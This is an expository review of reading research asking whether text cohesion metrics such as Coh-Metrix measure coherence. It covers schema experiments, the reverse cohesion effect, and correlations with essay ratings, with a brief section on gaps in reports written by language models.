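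Researchers wrote two passages of about 145 words. One begins "Rocky slowly got up from the mat, planning his escape." Most people take Rocky for a prisoner, but every sentence also fits a wrestler in a hold. In the other, four friends meet on a Saturday night to play, and the text fits either cards or woodwind music. The readers were 30 students training to teach music and 30 from weight-lifting classes, whom the researchers expected to know about wrestling. Each multiple-choice question had two correct answers, one for each interpretation of the passage.

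On the Rocky passage, the weight-lifters chose the correct wrestling answer 64 per cent of the time and the music students 28 per cent. On the other passage, the music students chose the correct music answer 71 per cent of the time and the weight-lifters 29 per cent. Individual scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, so most people had read one story or the other rather than a mixture. When asked afterwards, 62 per cent said a second interpretation had never occurred to them. Another 20 per cent had thought of one only during the test or the final questionnaire.

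The music students were all women and the weight-lifters all men, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to what they had studied. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981), in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, mention a later study in which sex and college subject were both related to how people interpreted the text. They add that replications mostly gave the same results, though more readers noticed the ambiguity.

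The two groups in the original experiment did not differ in how much they learned overall. A weight-lifter who thought the passage was about wrestling and a music student who thought it was about a prison could both have called it perfectly coherent. A reader can therefore find a text very coherent and still misunderstand it, which complicates the idea that coherence is a single quantity. This also makes misreadings hard to catch. Nearly a third of the written recalls did not clearly show which story the reader had in mind.

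### Weddings in India and America

*A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson, 1978; journal version 1979) tested readers with personal letters, which are closer to ordinary writing than the ambiguous passages devised for laboratory studies. Adults from the United States and India read two letters, one about an American wedding and one about an Indian wedding, and wrote each out from memory. Both groups read the letter from their own culture faster and recalled more of it. They also added details that were not in that letter but fitted the customs. They distorted the foreign letter more.

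Carrell notes that the Indian readers were slower and recalled less overall, since they were working in a second language. This doesn't undermine the result, because each group read both letters. Neither a harder letter nor a weaker group of readers could make both groups do better on the letter about a wedding in their own culture.

*Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, 1981) follows up by examining what happened to the connectives in readers' recalls. Each letter had six sentences with a causal or adversative connective such as *because* or *even though*. In four of the six, the reader needed to know the culture to see why one clause followed from the other. In the American letter, for example, the writer is surprised that the men were in such good shape, because they had been to a stag party and come home at three in the morning. Eight Indian readers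 remembered only the stag party from this sentence, losing the causal link despite the explicit *because*.

American readers recalled more of the connectives in three of those four sentences. Where the link needed no cultural knowledge, the groups differed much less. Some readers kept a connective but used it to join the wrong clauses, and whenever the result violated the customs described, the reader was from the other culture. The results for the Indian letter were less clear, partly because readers mixed up two adjacent sentences. Contrary to one prediction, foreign readers were no more likely to recall both clauses and drop the connective between them. Eight sentences is a small sample, but the pattern in the American letter is what one would expect if a connective signals only that a link exists and readers have to work out what it is.

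Steffensen then had an Indian woman and an American woman read the start of the Indian letter a clause at a time and comment as they went. In the letter, the groom's parents made no trouble, "even though Prema's husband is their only son". The Indian reader explained that parents of an only son can demand a lot, so their good behaviour was worth mentioning. The American reader guessed that the groom had married a woman of lower social status. Both women looked for the contrast that *even though* signals, but they found different ones.

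The American also misread a pronoun at first. The letter calls the bride's parents lucky that the groom had asked their permission to see her, and the American thought *they* meant the couple until she had read the whole sentence. Steffensen concludes that cohesion is a potential that readers can fully realise only if they identify the right schemata. A program counts one connective whichever woman is reading.

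### Knowing the subject and knowing the form

The wedding letters test content schemata, a reader's knowledge of a subject. Carrell reports that the two letters were organised similarly, so the readers' trouble came from the customs.

Readers who know the subject can still be confused by a text's arrangement if they lack the right formal schema, the knowledge of how that type of text is organized. Carrell cites John Hinds's work on *ki-shō-ten-ketsu*, a traditional Japanese pattern for expository prose in which the writer introduces a topic, develops it, turns to something that seems only loosely connected, and concludes. Hinds had Japanese and English speakers read texts built this way, each group in its own language. The English speakers found them harder, especially when they had to recall them after a delay. They could follow the sentences but didn't expect an essay to include such a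 turn. Local overlap would probably drop at the turn, and by the same amount for a Japanese reader who expected it.

Carrell's 1987 experiment compared the effects of knowing a text's content and knowing its form. Muslim students and Catholic students from Spanish-speaking backgrounds, all learning English, read a fictionalised life of a Saint Catherine and one of a man named Ali Affani. Half of each group read the texts in a familiar, well-organised form and half in an altered one. Familiar content in an unfamiliar form was easier than unfamiliar content in a familiar form, but form mattered more for grasping the main episodes and the order of events. A 5,000-word report has much more of that structure to keep track of than a short biography, so the advantage of content might shrink in long texts.

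In most of these comparisons, the groups already had different backgrounds and could have differed in other ways too. Teaching experiments avoid this problem. Floyd and Carrell taught one group of English learners the cultural background of some test passages, and those students understood more than a control group did. In another of Carrell's experiments, one week of lessons on common ways of organising a text improved recall, and the improvement remained three weeks later.

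### What the speaker leaves out

Readers need this knowledge because writers leave so much unsaid. Carrell borrows a very short story in which Jane, invited to Jack's birthday party, wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. The writer never mentions presents, shops, money or the rattle of coins. Spelling these out would be tedious for readers who grew up with such parties, but readers who didn't may see no connection between the kite and the silent bank.

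The Indian woman in Steffensen's study described the same choice from the writer's side. When she was asked what would follow a sentence about the ceremony, she said, "I wouldn't tell her about the ceremony at all because I assume she knows". She expected news about the people instead.

In conversation, a speaker who overestimates what the listener knows soon finds out, because the listener frowns or asks. Steffensen points out that writers have to guess in advance what their readers know, and that nothing corrects a wrong guess. Writers can use phrases like "as you know" to supply background without insulting readers who already have it. Spiro adds that the problem may be rarer than one would think, since cooperative speakers are supposed to provide whatever their audience lacks.

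But to do that they have to notice the lack, and knowledge that feels universal is easy to overlook. Steffensen describes another experiment, in which Australian Aboriginal women retold two stories about illness, one based on Aboriginal beliefs and one on Western medicine. They used a heavier creole for the Aboriginal story, even though they could have guessed that the experimenter was unfamiliar with the treatment in it. Steffensen suggests that the women held these beliefs so deeply that they took them to be common ground. Other explanations are possible, such as that the women used the language in which people usually tell that kind of story.

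A text can be coherent to its writer but not to its reader. The writer starts with a situation model and puts only part of it into words. Rereading is a weak test of one's own prose because the writer fills each gap from the same model, usually without noticing the gap.

### When the speaker is a language model

These speakers were all people, but part of the account also applies to language models, without any assumption about what goes on inside them. What model-written text leaves out depends on the training data and the material in the prompt. Suppose a model works through forty files and then writes a report that mentions "the second fallback", a label that appears in its working notes but nowhere else in the report. For a reader who has only the report, this is the same kind of gap as the only son in Prema's letter. An evaluator can test this diagnosis by giving some readers the notes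 and seeing whether the difficulty disappears.

The mismatch arises in a similar way when the prompt doesn't describe the intended reader, because the model then has little to go on beyond what is typical in its training data. Someone who requested the report in a chat can ask what "the second fallback" means, which allows the repairs that Steffensen found missing from written text. A colleague who receives the report by email usually can't ask.

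Saying that a text was coherent to its human writer means that the writer had a situation model when writing it, and one can ask the writer about that model. Whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called a situation model is a question about its internal workings, and fluent text does not settle it. A gap in the model's output also does not show that the model treated something as shared knowledge. A connecting fact may have been left out, or there may never have been a connection.

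Asking the model to supply the missing link helps only a little. A good answer shows that the ideas can be connected, but the model may have made up the connection in response to the question. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference from human writers is one of degree. Readers can struggle to follow the text whether the writer omitted a link or the link does not exist, and a cohesion score can't distinguish the two.

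### Carrell's argument and the replies

Carrell drew on this research in the 1982 paper *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* to argue that procedures such as Halliday and Hasan's can't account for coherence because they ignore what the reader contributes. Carrell also argued that these procedures encourage people to think of coherence as a configuration of features in the text. The paper ended by advising language teachers not to expect cohesion theory to solve their students' problems with coherence in reading and writing.

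The dispute lasted for years, and Glenn Fulcher was still reviewing it in 1989, in *Cohesion and Coherence in Theory and Reading Research*. One defence of Halliday and Hasan is that, as Steffensen notes, they define a text by cohesion together with register, the variety of language that suits a situation. That defence is fair to the two linguists, but it doesn't apply to a program that counts ties and ignores register. Steffensen's readers also needed the right background to recognise the register.

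Steffensen's position lies between the two camps. If cohesion is a potential that some readers can realise, then ties are worth studying, but a count of them measures the text's potential and not how much of it a particular reader realises.

The case against text-only scores is stronger than a slogan, and its premises are easy to state:

1. The coherence of a text can differ from one reader to another.
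2. A cohesion score depends on the text alone.
3. A measure of coherence for each reader would have to differ wherever coherence does.

It follows that no cohesion score measures coherence for each reader. The second premise is true by construction, even for LSA, and the third is close to a definition of measurement. The argument therefore depends on the first, which Bransford and Johnson's table demonstrates directly. On a seven-point scale, people who never heard the topic gave the recording 2.29, and those who heard it first gave it 4.50. Any score that predicts a single number for both groups must be wrong by at least 1.1 points for one of them.

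Adding more indices doesn't help, and neither does a better embedding model, as long as the only input is the text.

### Can a score predict the average reader?

Most evaluators want to know which of two models writes more coherently for people like their users, so they don't need a separate score for each reader. Once that population is fixed, each text has an average coherence across its readers. If those readers know much the same things, a score computed from the text alone might predict the average well enough. This is the best reply to the argument, which as stated doesn't refute it.

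Whether it succeeds depends on how readers differ. The rating that reader *r* gives text *t* splits into parts:

$$C(t,r) = \mu + a_t + b_r + (ab)_{tr} + \varepsilon$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a<sub>t</sub>* is how coherent people in general find this text, *b<sub>r</sub>* is how generous this reader is with every text, (*ab*)<sub>*tr*</sub> is how well this text suits this reader, and *ε* is noise. A reader's strictness does not affect a comparison of two texts, because a strict reader marks both down. But (*ab*)<sub>*tr*</sub> can reverse the order of the two texts from one reader to another.

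If American readers gave the American wedding letter 6 and the Indian letter 4, and Indian readers did the opposite, then in a population that is nine-tenths American, the American letter would average 5.8 and the Indian letter 4.2. In a population that is nine-tenths Indian, the averages would be reversed. A cohesion score ranks the letters the same way for both populations, so it would be wrong about one of them.

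Some evidence suggests that the fit between reader and text may have only a small effect within a single population. If Anderson and colleagues are right, attempts to replicate Bartlett failed because the writer and readers shared schemata, which made the effects of knowledge hard to see. Steffensen also concedes that experimenters choose or write their texts to show the largest effect.

Reynolds and colleagues looked for differences within one country by giving 186 eighth-grade pupils in Illinois a letter in which two boys in a lunch queue trade insults. The boys were "sounding", a game of ritual insult found mainly in Black communities. In their summaries, Black pupils more often described verbal play and white pupils more often described a fight. But when they rated statements about the episode, both groups found those that fitted a fight more likely than those that fitted sounding. In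 the researchers' statistics, this shared preference accounts for about 35 times as much of the variation in the ratings as the difference between the groups. Reynolds and colleagues suspected that their materials had blurred the contrast and revised them for a second experiment. Even so, a prediction for the average pupil would have fitted the first experiment's ratings fairly well.

Other results fit the reply less well. Anderson and colleagues gave the passage about cards and music to 60 students from one introductory psychology course, a group most evaluators would accept as a single population. Answers to a questionnaire about the students' backgrounds correlated at 0.53 with how they interpreted the passage, so background accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in interpretation. (The figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it combines several questions in a small sample.)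 Carrell also describes work by Alderson and Urquhart, who gave students from several university departments texts meant to be general enough for everybody. Students in some departments found the texts easier than others did, and the science and engineering students appeared to be worse readers than they were in their own fields.

An average can also fail to describe any individual reader. If half the readers of a report follow it completely and half are lost, the mean falls in the middle of the scale.

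A further difficulty would remain even if all readers knew the same things, because texts differ in how much of that shared knowledge they need and in whether they need something the readers lack. In a town where everyone follows football and nobody has been to an Indian wedding, Enkvist's match report, with its whistle and its chalk line, would make sense to everyone, but Prema's letter would puzzle them all. Although the readers agree, the letter could easily score higher on overlap, since the match report repeats hardly any words.

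The reply is therefore strongest when the texts have the same subject and readers and leave about the same amount unsaid. An evaluator can keep the subject the same by giving two models the same prompt, and can also choose the readers. But part of the evaluator's task is to find out how much each model leaves unsaid and whether those readers can supply it.

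## Do readers understand a more cohesive text better?

The studies of washing clothes and weddings kept the wording fixed and varied what readers knew. To find out whether cohesion itself helps, researchers have to vary the wording instead. They write two versions of one text, add explicit links to one, and test readers on both. Added cohesion often helps, though less reliably than one might expect, and some readers learn more from the version with fewer links.

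### Four versions of one text

In a 1996 paper, *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch reported two experiments in which junior high school students read about science. In one, students read one of three versions of a biology text, and did better with versions that had a clearer overall organisation and more explanation.

Later researchers most often cite the other experiment, which used a text about heart disease. The team varied local and global cohesion separately. To raise local cohesion, they replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, kept to one term for each thing and added connectives. To raise global cohesion, they added headings and sentences that stated the theme of a section. This gave four versions, one with both kinds of change, one with neither, and two with only one kind. The paper calls both properties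 "coherence", although the team changed the wording of the text.

The researchers also measured how much each student already knew about the subject. After reading, students wrote down what they remembered, sorted key words into groups, and answered four kinds of question. Text-based questions could be answered from a single sentence. Bridging questions required connecting statements from different sentences, elaborative questions required connecting the text with outside knowledge, and problem-solving questions required applying the text to a new situation.

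Students who knew little about the subject did better with the most cohesive version, while those who knew more did better with the least cohesive one on tasks that required them to go beyond the text, such as solving problems and sorting key words. Researchers call this second result the reverse cohesion effect. It did not appear in recall or in answers to text-based questions.

Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) quotes the paper's conclusion that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say". That conclusion goes further than the results, since the students who knew little needed the explicit version. Editing Research's advice to textbook authors is more careful, suggesting that they might leave out an occasional *therefore* so that students make the connection themselves, but should first consider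 what those students know.

### How a gap could help

The explanation comes from Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model, a theory of reading with three levels of representation. The surface level holds the words and syntax, the textbase holds the meaning of what the text states, and the situation model adds what the reader already knows.

A schoolbook passage about heat shows how cohesion is supposed to help readers. McNamara, Ozuru and Floyd (2011) used it in an experiment with children, reported in *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*. The original has a sentence stating that most metals are good conductors, followed by one about cooking with metal pots.

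1. The reader finds no connective between the two sentences, which is a cohesion gap.
2. To connect them, the reader searches memory for what they know about conductors and cooking.
3. A reader who knows that conductors let heat through infers that this is why metal suits a cooking pot. This is a bridging inference.
4. The inference ties the text to the reader's own knowledge, so the reader can recall the idea more easily later and apply it elsewhere, for example to explain why a pan has a wooden handle.

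A reader who doesn't know what a conductor does stops at step 2 with two separate facts about metal. In the revised version, the researchers joined the sentences with *because* and stated that heat moves through the pot to the food. This gives novices the connection, but it also means that knowledgeable readers no longer have to work it out. The theory is that readers better integrate a connection with what they already know when they work it out themselves.

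(In this excerpt, every pair of neighbouring sentences shares a noun both before and after the revision. Local overlap is therefore 1 in both versions, and only a count of connectives would register the difference.)

It is unclear what the reverse cohesion effect implies about coherence. A knowledgeable reader who fills many gaps in a less cohesive text may build a better connected situation model, and in that sense the text is more coherent for that reader. The same reader might still say it was harder to follow. The 1996 tasks measured what students had learned, which matters most for a textbook. Someone who asks a language model for a report may care more about reading it quickly, and would not want the reasons left out.

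### Which knowledgeable readers benefit

If a gap in cohesion helps because it makes readers search their memory, it should help only those who would not otherwise do so. O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect* with 143 college students, who read either a high- or low-cohesion version of a text. Only less skilled readers with high knowledge did better with the low-cohesion version. Skilled readers with high knowledge did better with the high-cohesion version, as did readers with low knowledge.

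This fits the mechanism well. Skilled readers connect ideas even when the text doesn't require it, so a gap only gives them extra work. Less skilled readers who know the subject may not use that knowledge until they meet a gap. Gaps therefore benefit a much narrower group than everyone who knows the subject.

O'Reilly and McNamara found the interaction between cohesion and knowledge on text-based questions but not on questions that required bridging inferences, the reverse of the 1996 result. This fits less well with the idea that gaps help by enriching the situation model, because the benefit should then be least likely to appear on text-based questions. A richer situation model might also help people remember individual statements, but that explanation would fit almost any pattern of results.

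### Sixth-graders and tariffs

Fifteen years before the heart disease experiment, Freebody and Anderson looked for a related interaction in *Effects of Vocabulary Difficulty, Text Cohesion, and Schema Availability on Reading Comprehension* (1981). They proposed a "compensation hypothesis" that readers who lack one source of help with a text can use another. If so, difficult words should reduce comprehension only a little in a cohesive text but a lot in one with few links.

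They tested this on 75 sixth-graders in Illinois, using three social studies passages of 250 to 300 words about fuels, trade laws and the sea. The high-cohesion versions repeated nouns and had many connectives. For the low-cohesion versions, they removed connectives and either replaced repeated nouns with pronouns or left them out. A third set, which they called "inconsiderate", added eight irrelevant statements to the low-cohesion text. Half the children read versions in which rare synonyms replaced one content word in four.

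The researchers found that the interaction between vocabulary and cohesion accounted for "precisely nil variance" on recall, summaries and a test of recognising sentences. Cohesion alone accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation within children's recall scores, while the choice of passage accounted for 35.2 per cent. Difficult words lowered recall and made summaries worse.

Cohesion affected answers to a few test items. In the high-cohesion passage about fuels, the words *but now* separated the traditional uses of windmills from recent ones, while the other versions had only *and*. When asked whether windmills had been used to pump water in recent times, 74 per cent of children who had read *but now* answered correctly, against 39 and 45 per cent for the other two versions. Few of the test sentences depended on a connective like this, so the test may have missed other such effects.

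Freebody and Anderson consider two explanations for the weak results. Readers may bridge most gaps but with more effort, which would explain why the inconsiderate versions did the most harm when children read them last and were perhaps tired. Alternatively, cohesive ties may not matter much in reading, as one would expect if Morgan and Sellner were right that cohesion is a by-product of coherent content.

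A cohesion metric may not detect the irrelevant statements in the inconsiderate passages, because each one began from a word in the sentence before it. For instance, a sentence about new businesses needing to hire people came after one about tariffs that help businesses get started. A program that counts shared nouns would record a link between the two.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the sentence structure the same and changed the topic. Another 82 sixth-graders each read one passage on a familiar topic and one on an unfamiliar topic. One pair of topics was a supermarket and a *sing-sing*, a musical gathering of villages in New Guinea. The other was horseshoes and *huta*, an American Indian throwing game. The passages in each pair had matching sentences and differed only in the words the topic required, so an overlap index should give both nearly the same score. The children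 still recalled more of the familiar passages, with average scores of 8.7 against 7.2.

The children also did far better at recognising sentences from the familiar passages, but much of that gap probably has little to do with reading. Only one of the 41 children who read about the supermarket accepted a statement that shoppers pay twice for everything, and a child could reject that without having read the passage. Familiarity did not interact with vocabulary either, which was a second result against the compensation hypothesis.

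These results don't directly contradict the 1996 ones. Freebody and Anderson tested for interactions with vocabulary, but did not measure what each child knew about fuels or trade. If extra links helped some children and held others back, the average effect could easily have been close to zero. However, if the average hid large opposing effects, one might have expected the effect of cohesion to vary with general language ability, and it did not.

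The kind of revision may also explain part of the difference. Freebody and Anderson tried to change the links without changing the content. Later studies often added definitions and background as well, so any gains in comprehension may come from the extra information rather than the links. A low-cohesion text can also have gaps that readers can fill only with outside knowledge, and such a text favors knowledgeable readers by design.

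### Stories and science in the fourth grade

The 2011 experiment with the passage about heat examined cohesion, genre and knowledge together. Sixty-five American fourth-graders, aged nine to eleven, each read two stories and two science texts, one of each in its original version and one revised. The researchers revised the originals by replacing pronouns, adding connectives and headings, and putting events in chronological order, but mostly avoided adding explanations. The children answered twelve multiple-choice questions about each text and recalled it twice, once freely and once in response to prompts about particular parts ("cued recall"). The researchers split the children into a lower and a higher half by their scores on a test of general knowledge.

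| Texts | Average argument overlap | Multiple-choice, all children | Cued recall, lower knowledge | Cued recall, higher knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, original | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Stories, revised | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Science, original | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Science, revised | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Argument overlap, the version of local overlap that includes pronouns, is averaged over the two texts in each row. The other columns are proportions of the maximum score.

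Children answered a little under one more multiple-choice question correctly, out of twelve, when the stories were revised. Revising the science texts did not help. McNamara and colleagues suggest that the children needed background information, which extra links could not supply. For example, the revised passage on plants repeats *mineral* and adds *instead* to a definition, but a child learns nothing new about minerals from either change.

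On cued recall, children with more knowledge remembered more of the original stories than of the revised ones (0.39 against 0.30). The researchers had predicted this reverse cohesion effect for familiar material. The other measures support it less than the paper suggests. In free recall, the difference was smaller (0.22 against 0.19) and not statistically significant. On the multiple-choice questions, the same children scored higher with the revised stories (0.81 against 0.77), although the paper's text lists this result as part of the same tendency.

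The scoring may also have produced some of the effect. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers gave credit only for ideas in the original. The revised texts were 21 to 37 per cent longer, and children got no credit for remembering the added details. Knowledgeable children may have remembered more of these details and so lost the most credit. The experiment also offers little evidence about the mechanism, since inferences made up only 3 per cent of what children produced in cued recall and 1 per cent in free recall.

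For stories, revision raised cued recall by 0.03 for children with less knowledge, a gain that was not statistically reliable, and lowered it by 0.09 for children with more. Taken at face value, these figures mean that which version is better on average depends on the mix of readers, as with the wedding letters. This is one reason to adapt a text to its readers, which researchers have begun to do with language models.

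### What the 2010 validation established

Researchers had long followed guidelines to make texts more or less cohesive, but they had no objective way to check whether they had succeeded. McNamara, Graesser and colleagues (2014) write in *The Importance of Text Cohesion* that this need led to Coh-Metrix. The experiments also provided a test of the program, because if it measured cohesion, it should distinguish the more and less cohesive versions of a text.

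In *Capturing Linguistic Features of Cohesion* (2010), McNamara, Louwerse, McCarthy and Graesser used Coh-Metrix to analyze 19 pairs of texts from 12 published studies, each pair with a high-cohesion and a low-cohesion version. The cohesion indices distinguished the two versions, both individually and in combination.

Traditional readability formulas wrongly rated more cohesive texts as harder to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates a school grade from the length of words and sentences, and adding links usually makes sentences longer. In an example from the Transliteracies Project, readers better understood the high-cohesion version of a text on cell mitosis, but Flesch-Kincaid put that version at grade 11.2 and the low-cohesion one at 9.3. All four revised texts in the fourth-grade experiment also received a higher grade level than their originals. Coh-Metrix is clearly better than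 Flesch-Kincaid for checking whether an editor has added links to a text.

Coh-Metrix also helps experimenters check whether their texts differ in ways other than cohesion. *Computational Analyses of Multilevel Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser and McNamara, 2011) used it to measure both cohesion and possible extraneous variables in texts from published cohesion experiments. If a text revised for cohesion also uses words that are more common, for instance, readers might understand it better for that reason alone.

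The validation of Coh-Metrix tested whether its indices detect deliberate changes in cohesion. Writers typically produced the high-cohesion version of each text by repeating nouns and adding connectives, which are features that Coh-Metrix counts. The writers, rather than readers, decided which version counted as high-cohesion, so the test leaves open whether the scores measure coherence.

The comparison was also easier than the one most evaluators face. Two versions of a text share their topic, genre and most of their content, so these can't account for much of the difference in scores. Reports by two language models share less than that, even when both answer the same prompt. In the fourth-grade experiment, the original science texts and the revised stories had almost the same overlap, 0.72 and 0.74, but children answered 57 per cent of the questions on the science texts and 76 per cent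 of those on the stories. Harder questions on the science texts may explain some of that gap, but the overlap scores give no reason to expect it. In *The Importance of Text Cohesion*, McNamara, Graesser and colleagues (2014), who developed Coh-Metrix, warn that its predictions need to be qualified by who is reading and why.

The published experiments allow a more direct test of a cohesion score than comparing it with expert ratings of essays. They include both the text pairs and measurements of comprehension, so one could check whether the pairs with the largest rise in the score also produced the largest gains among readers. In the fourth-grade data, revision raised overlap by 0.27 and 0.32 in the two stories but by only 0.08 and 0.18 in the science texts, and only the stories produced a gain on the multiple-choice questions. This is the pattern one would hope for from a useful metric, but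 four texts are far too few to rely on, and on cued recall the result was the opposite for the more knowledgeable children.

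## Do cohesion scores agree with human ratings of coherence?

Experiments that add links to a text take a lot of work, because someone has to write the versions and test the readers. It is easier to take essays that people have rated and check whether those with higher cohesion scores also have higher ratings. Researchers have done this many times with student essays. The scores usually predict the ratings poorly, though measures of links between paragraphs do better than measures of links between sentences.

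### Twenty-six indices and 120 essays

In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) ran Coh-Metrix on 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University. Five writing tutors scored the essays for overall quality from 1 to 6, using the rubric of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The researchers compared the 67 low-scoring essays with the 53 high-scoring ones on 53 indices. Of these indices, 26 measured cohesion, 13 through overlap and 13 through connectives.

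None of the 26 cohesion indices differed significantly between the groups, and none correlated significantly with the scores. But the high-scoring essays had more words before the main verb (4.89 on average, against 4.06 in the low-scoring essays), a more varied vocabulary and rarer words. Together, these three features accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in scores, and all three tend to make a text harder to read.

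The group comparison used only 80 of the essays, and in a sample of that size a true correlation of 0.2 will fail to reach significance more often than not. But if most of the 26 indices had correlations that large, a few should still have reached significance.

Overlap can't detect a digression that repeats a noun from the surrounding text, as with the irrelevant statements in Freebody and Anderson's passages. The paper uses an example from Witte and Faigley (1981), in which two sentences about balls in general interrupt an account of a quarterback's pass. All four sentences mention a ball, so local and global overlap are both 1 with or without the digression.

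The researchers also compared two of the students' essays on whether television has replaced religion. Coh-Metrix measured about the same overlap and use of connectives in both, but the tutors had given one a high score and the other a low one. The researchers judged the high-scoring essay clearly more coherent, with a plainer thesis and better connected arguments. However, they already knew the scores, and the tutors had rated overall quality, which also includes vocabulary, grammar and critical thinking.

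### Ratings of coherence itself

In *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, Crossley and McNamara (2010) asked raters about coherence directly. They used 184 essays from the same university, 100 of which had been in the other study. Two experienced composition teachers rated every essay from 1 to 6 on overall quality and on 14 features. One feature, "reader orientation", covered overall coherence and ease of understanding.

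The researchers set aside a third of the essays and analysed the other 123. Rated coherence had the strongest correlation with overall quality of any feature, at 0.80, followed by relevance at 0.71.

They then compared the coherence ratings with Coh-Metrix. Several kinds of index, including those based on LSA, had no significant correlation with the ratings. The strongest correlations were these:

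| Index | Correlation with rated coherence |
|---|---|
| Anaphoric reference (pronouns and similar words that refer back to another sentence) | −0.35 |
| Causal particles and verbs | −0.26 |
| Subordinating conjunctions (*until*, *though*, *since*) | +0.24 |
| Positive temporal connectives | −0.24 |
| Causative subordinators | −0.21 |
| Content word overlap | −0.19 |

Five of the six correlations are negative, so ranking these essays by any of those five indices would be slightly less accurate than ranking them at random. Crossley and McNamara suspect that the one positive index actually measures sentence complexity, which raters tend to reward. None of the correlations is strong. Even anaphoric reference accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation in rated coherence, and content word overlap accounts for less than 4 per cent.

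### The ceiling set by rater agreement

The two teachers' coherence ratings correlated at only 0.37, compared with 0.53 for their ratings of overall quality. This disagreement limits how closely any metric can match the ratings, because no metric can predict the random part of a rating.

Averaging several raters cancels some of the randomness. If two raters correlate at *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over *k* raters, and the ceiling that follows from it, are:

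$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r} \qquad\qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Crossley and McNamara averaged two ratings. With *r* at 0.367, the reliability is 0.54 and the ceiling is 0.73. A metric that perfectly captured what the two teachers had in common would therefore correlate with their average at only about 0.73. With one rater the ceiling would be 0.61, and with ten it would be 0.92. (A third rater settled the largest disagreements, so the real ceiling in this study was probably a little above 0.73.)

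Dividing a correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be if the ratings were perfectly reliable. This changes the correlation from −0.35 to −0.48 for anaphoric reference and from −0.19 to −0.26 for content word overlap. Random disagreement pulls correlations towards zero but doesn't systematically reverse their sign. The teachers' weak agreement is therefore a poor explanation for the negative correlations, and if anything it makes the indices look better than they are.

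The formula treats all disagreement as noise, although some of it may reflect real differences between readers, which an average hides.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the correlation of 0.80 between coherence and quality. The teachers disagreed so much about each that the correlation could hardly exceed 0.61 if the errors in the two kinds of rating were independent. The most likely explanation for the higher figure is that the same two teachers gave both scores. A teacher who liked an essay may have scored it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The coherence ratings would then partly measure how good the essay seemed in general.

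### Why would links count against an essay?

Crossley and McNamara attribute the negative correlations to the raters' knowledge. The raters were highly educated, and the essays were on familiar subjects such as television and equality. Such readers can fill cohesion gaps themselves. This explanation extends the reverse cohesion effect from learning to rating.

The raters' knowledge doesn't fully explain a negative correlation between cohesion scores and coherence ratings. It could explain why the raters didn't need cohesive links, and hence a correlation near zero. But in O'Reilly and McNamara's 2007 experiment, knowledgeable readers who were also skilled did better with the more cohesive text. Composition teachers are presumably skilled readers, so that result would predict a positive correlation.

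The skill of the writers is a simpler explanation. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality and Development* (Crossley and Kim, 2022) reviews a comparison of ninth-grade, eleventh-grade and college writers, in which the more advanced writers used fewer connectives and repeated words less often. If weaker writers use connectives such as *because* more often and repeat a small set of nouns, their essays will have high cohesion scores and low ratings even if the links don't bother readers. The halo effect would strengthen this pattern, because raters who are impressed by a writer's vocabulary may also rate the essay as more coherent.

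The indices may also count references that readers can't follow. When a student writes "this shows that it is important", both "this" and "it" refer back to something, but a reader may not be able to tell what. An index of anaphoric reference can therefore rise with vague writing, which could explain why it had the strongest negative correlation.

If the raters' knowledge explains the result, readers who know less about the subject should produce positive correlations. If the writers' skill explains it, changing the readers may make little difference, but comparing essays by equally skilled writers should change the correlations. Crossley and McNamara's study can't separate the two explanations because it had one kind of rater and didn't measure the writers' skill independently of their essays.

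### Sentences and paragraphs

The 2010 study mostly measured links between sentences. Crossley and McNamara's 2011 follow-up, which they describe in *Say more and be more coherent* (2016), added indices of similarity between the beginning, middle and end of an essay. The sentence-level indices again had either no correlation with rated coherence or a negative one. But essays whose opening, middle and final paragraphs were closer in meaning tended to be rated more coherent.

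Crossley and Kim found a similar pattern with TAACO in 500 timed essays, which 250 students wrote at the start and end of a semester. Eleven features helped to predict overall quality. The strongest measured how far an essay used words typical of high-scoring essays, and the second strongest was the overlap of nouns and pronouns between a paragraph and the two after it. The researchers also considered overlap between sentences and several kinds of connective, but the final eleven included none of these.

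Paragraph overlap may reflect something raters notice that sentence overlap misses. A student can link each sentence to the last and still drift from the question, but a student who returns to the thesis in each paragraph will repeat its main terms. However, longer paragraphs are also more likely to share words, and longer essays usually get higher scores. Crossley and Kim deliberately left length out of their model, so some of the effect they attributed to paragraph overlap may be due to length.

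This pattern does not hold everywhere. *Sense-aware connective-based indices of cohesion and their relationship to cohesion ratings* (Lu and Hu, 2024) describes a study of argumentative essays written in English by Chinese university students. Word overlap between neighbouring sentences and between neighbouring paragraphs both correlated negatively with essay quality. Results for sentence-level links are even less consistent. Crossley and Kim's review of research on college writers includes positive, negative and null findings.

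### Adding links to the same essay

All of these studies compare essays by different people. Crossley and McNamara (2016) ran an experiment that changed each essay's cohesion while keeping the writer the same. Thirty-five first-year students wrote two essays each, with 25 minutes per essay, and then had 15 minutes to add at least two paragraphs of examples. An expert in discourse revised both the short and the long versions, repeating key words across sentences and paragraphs and replacing vague words such as *this* with what they referred to. This produced 280 texts.

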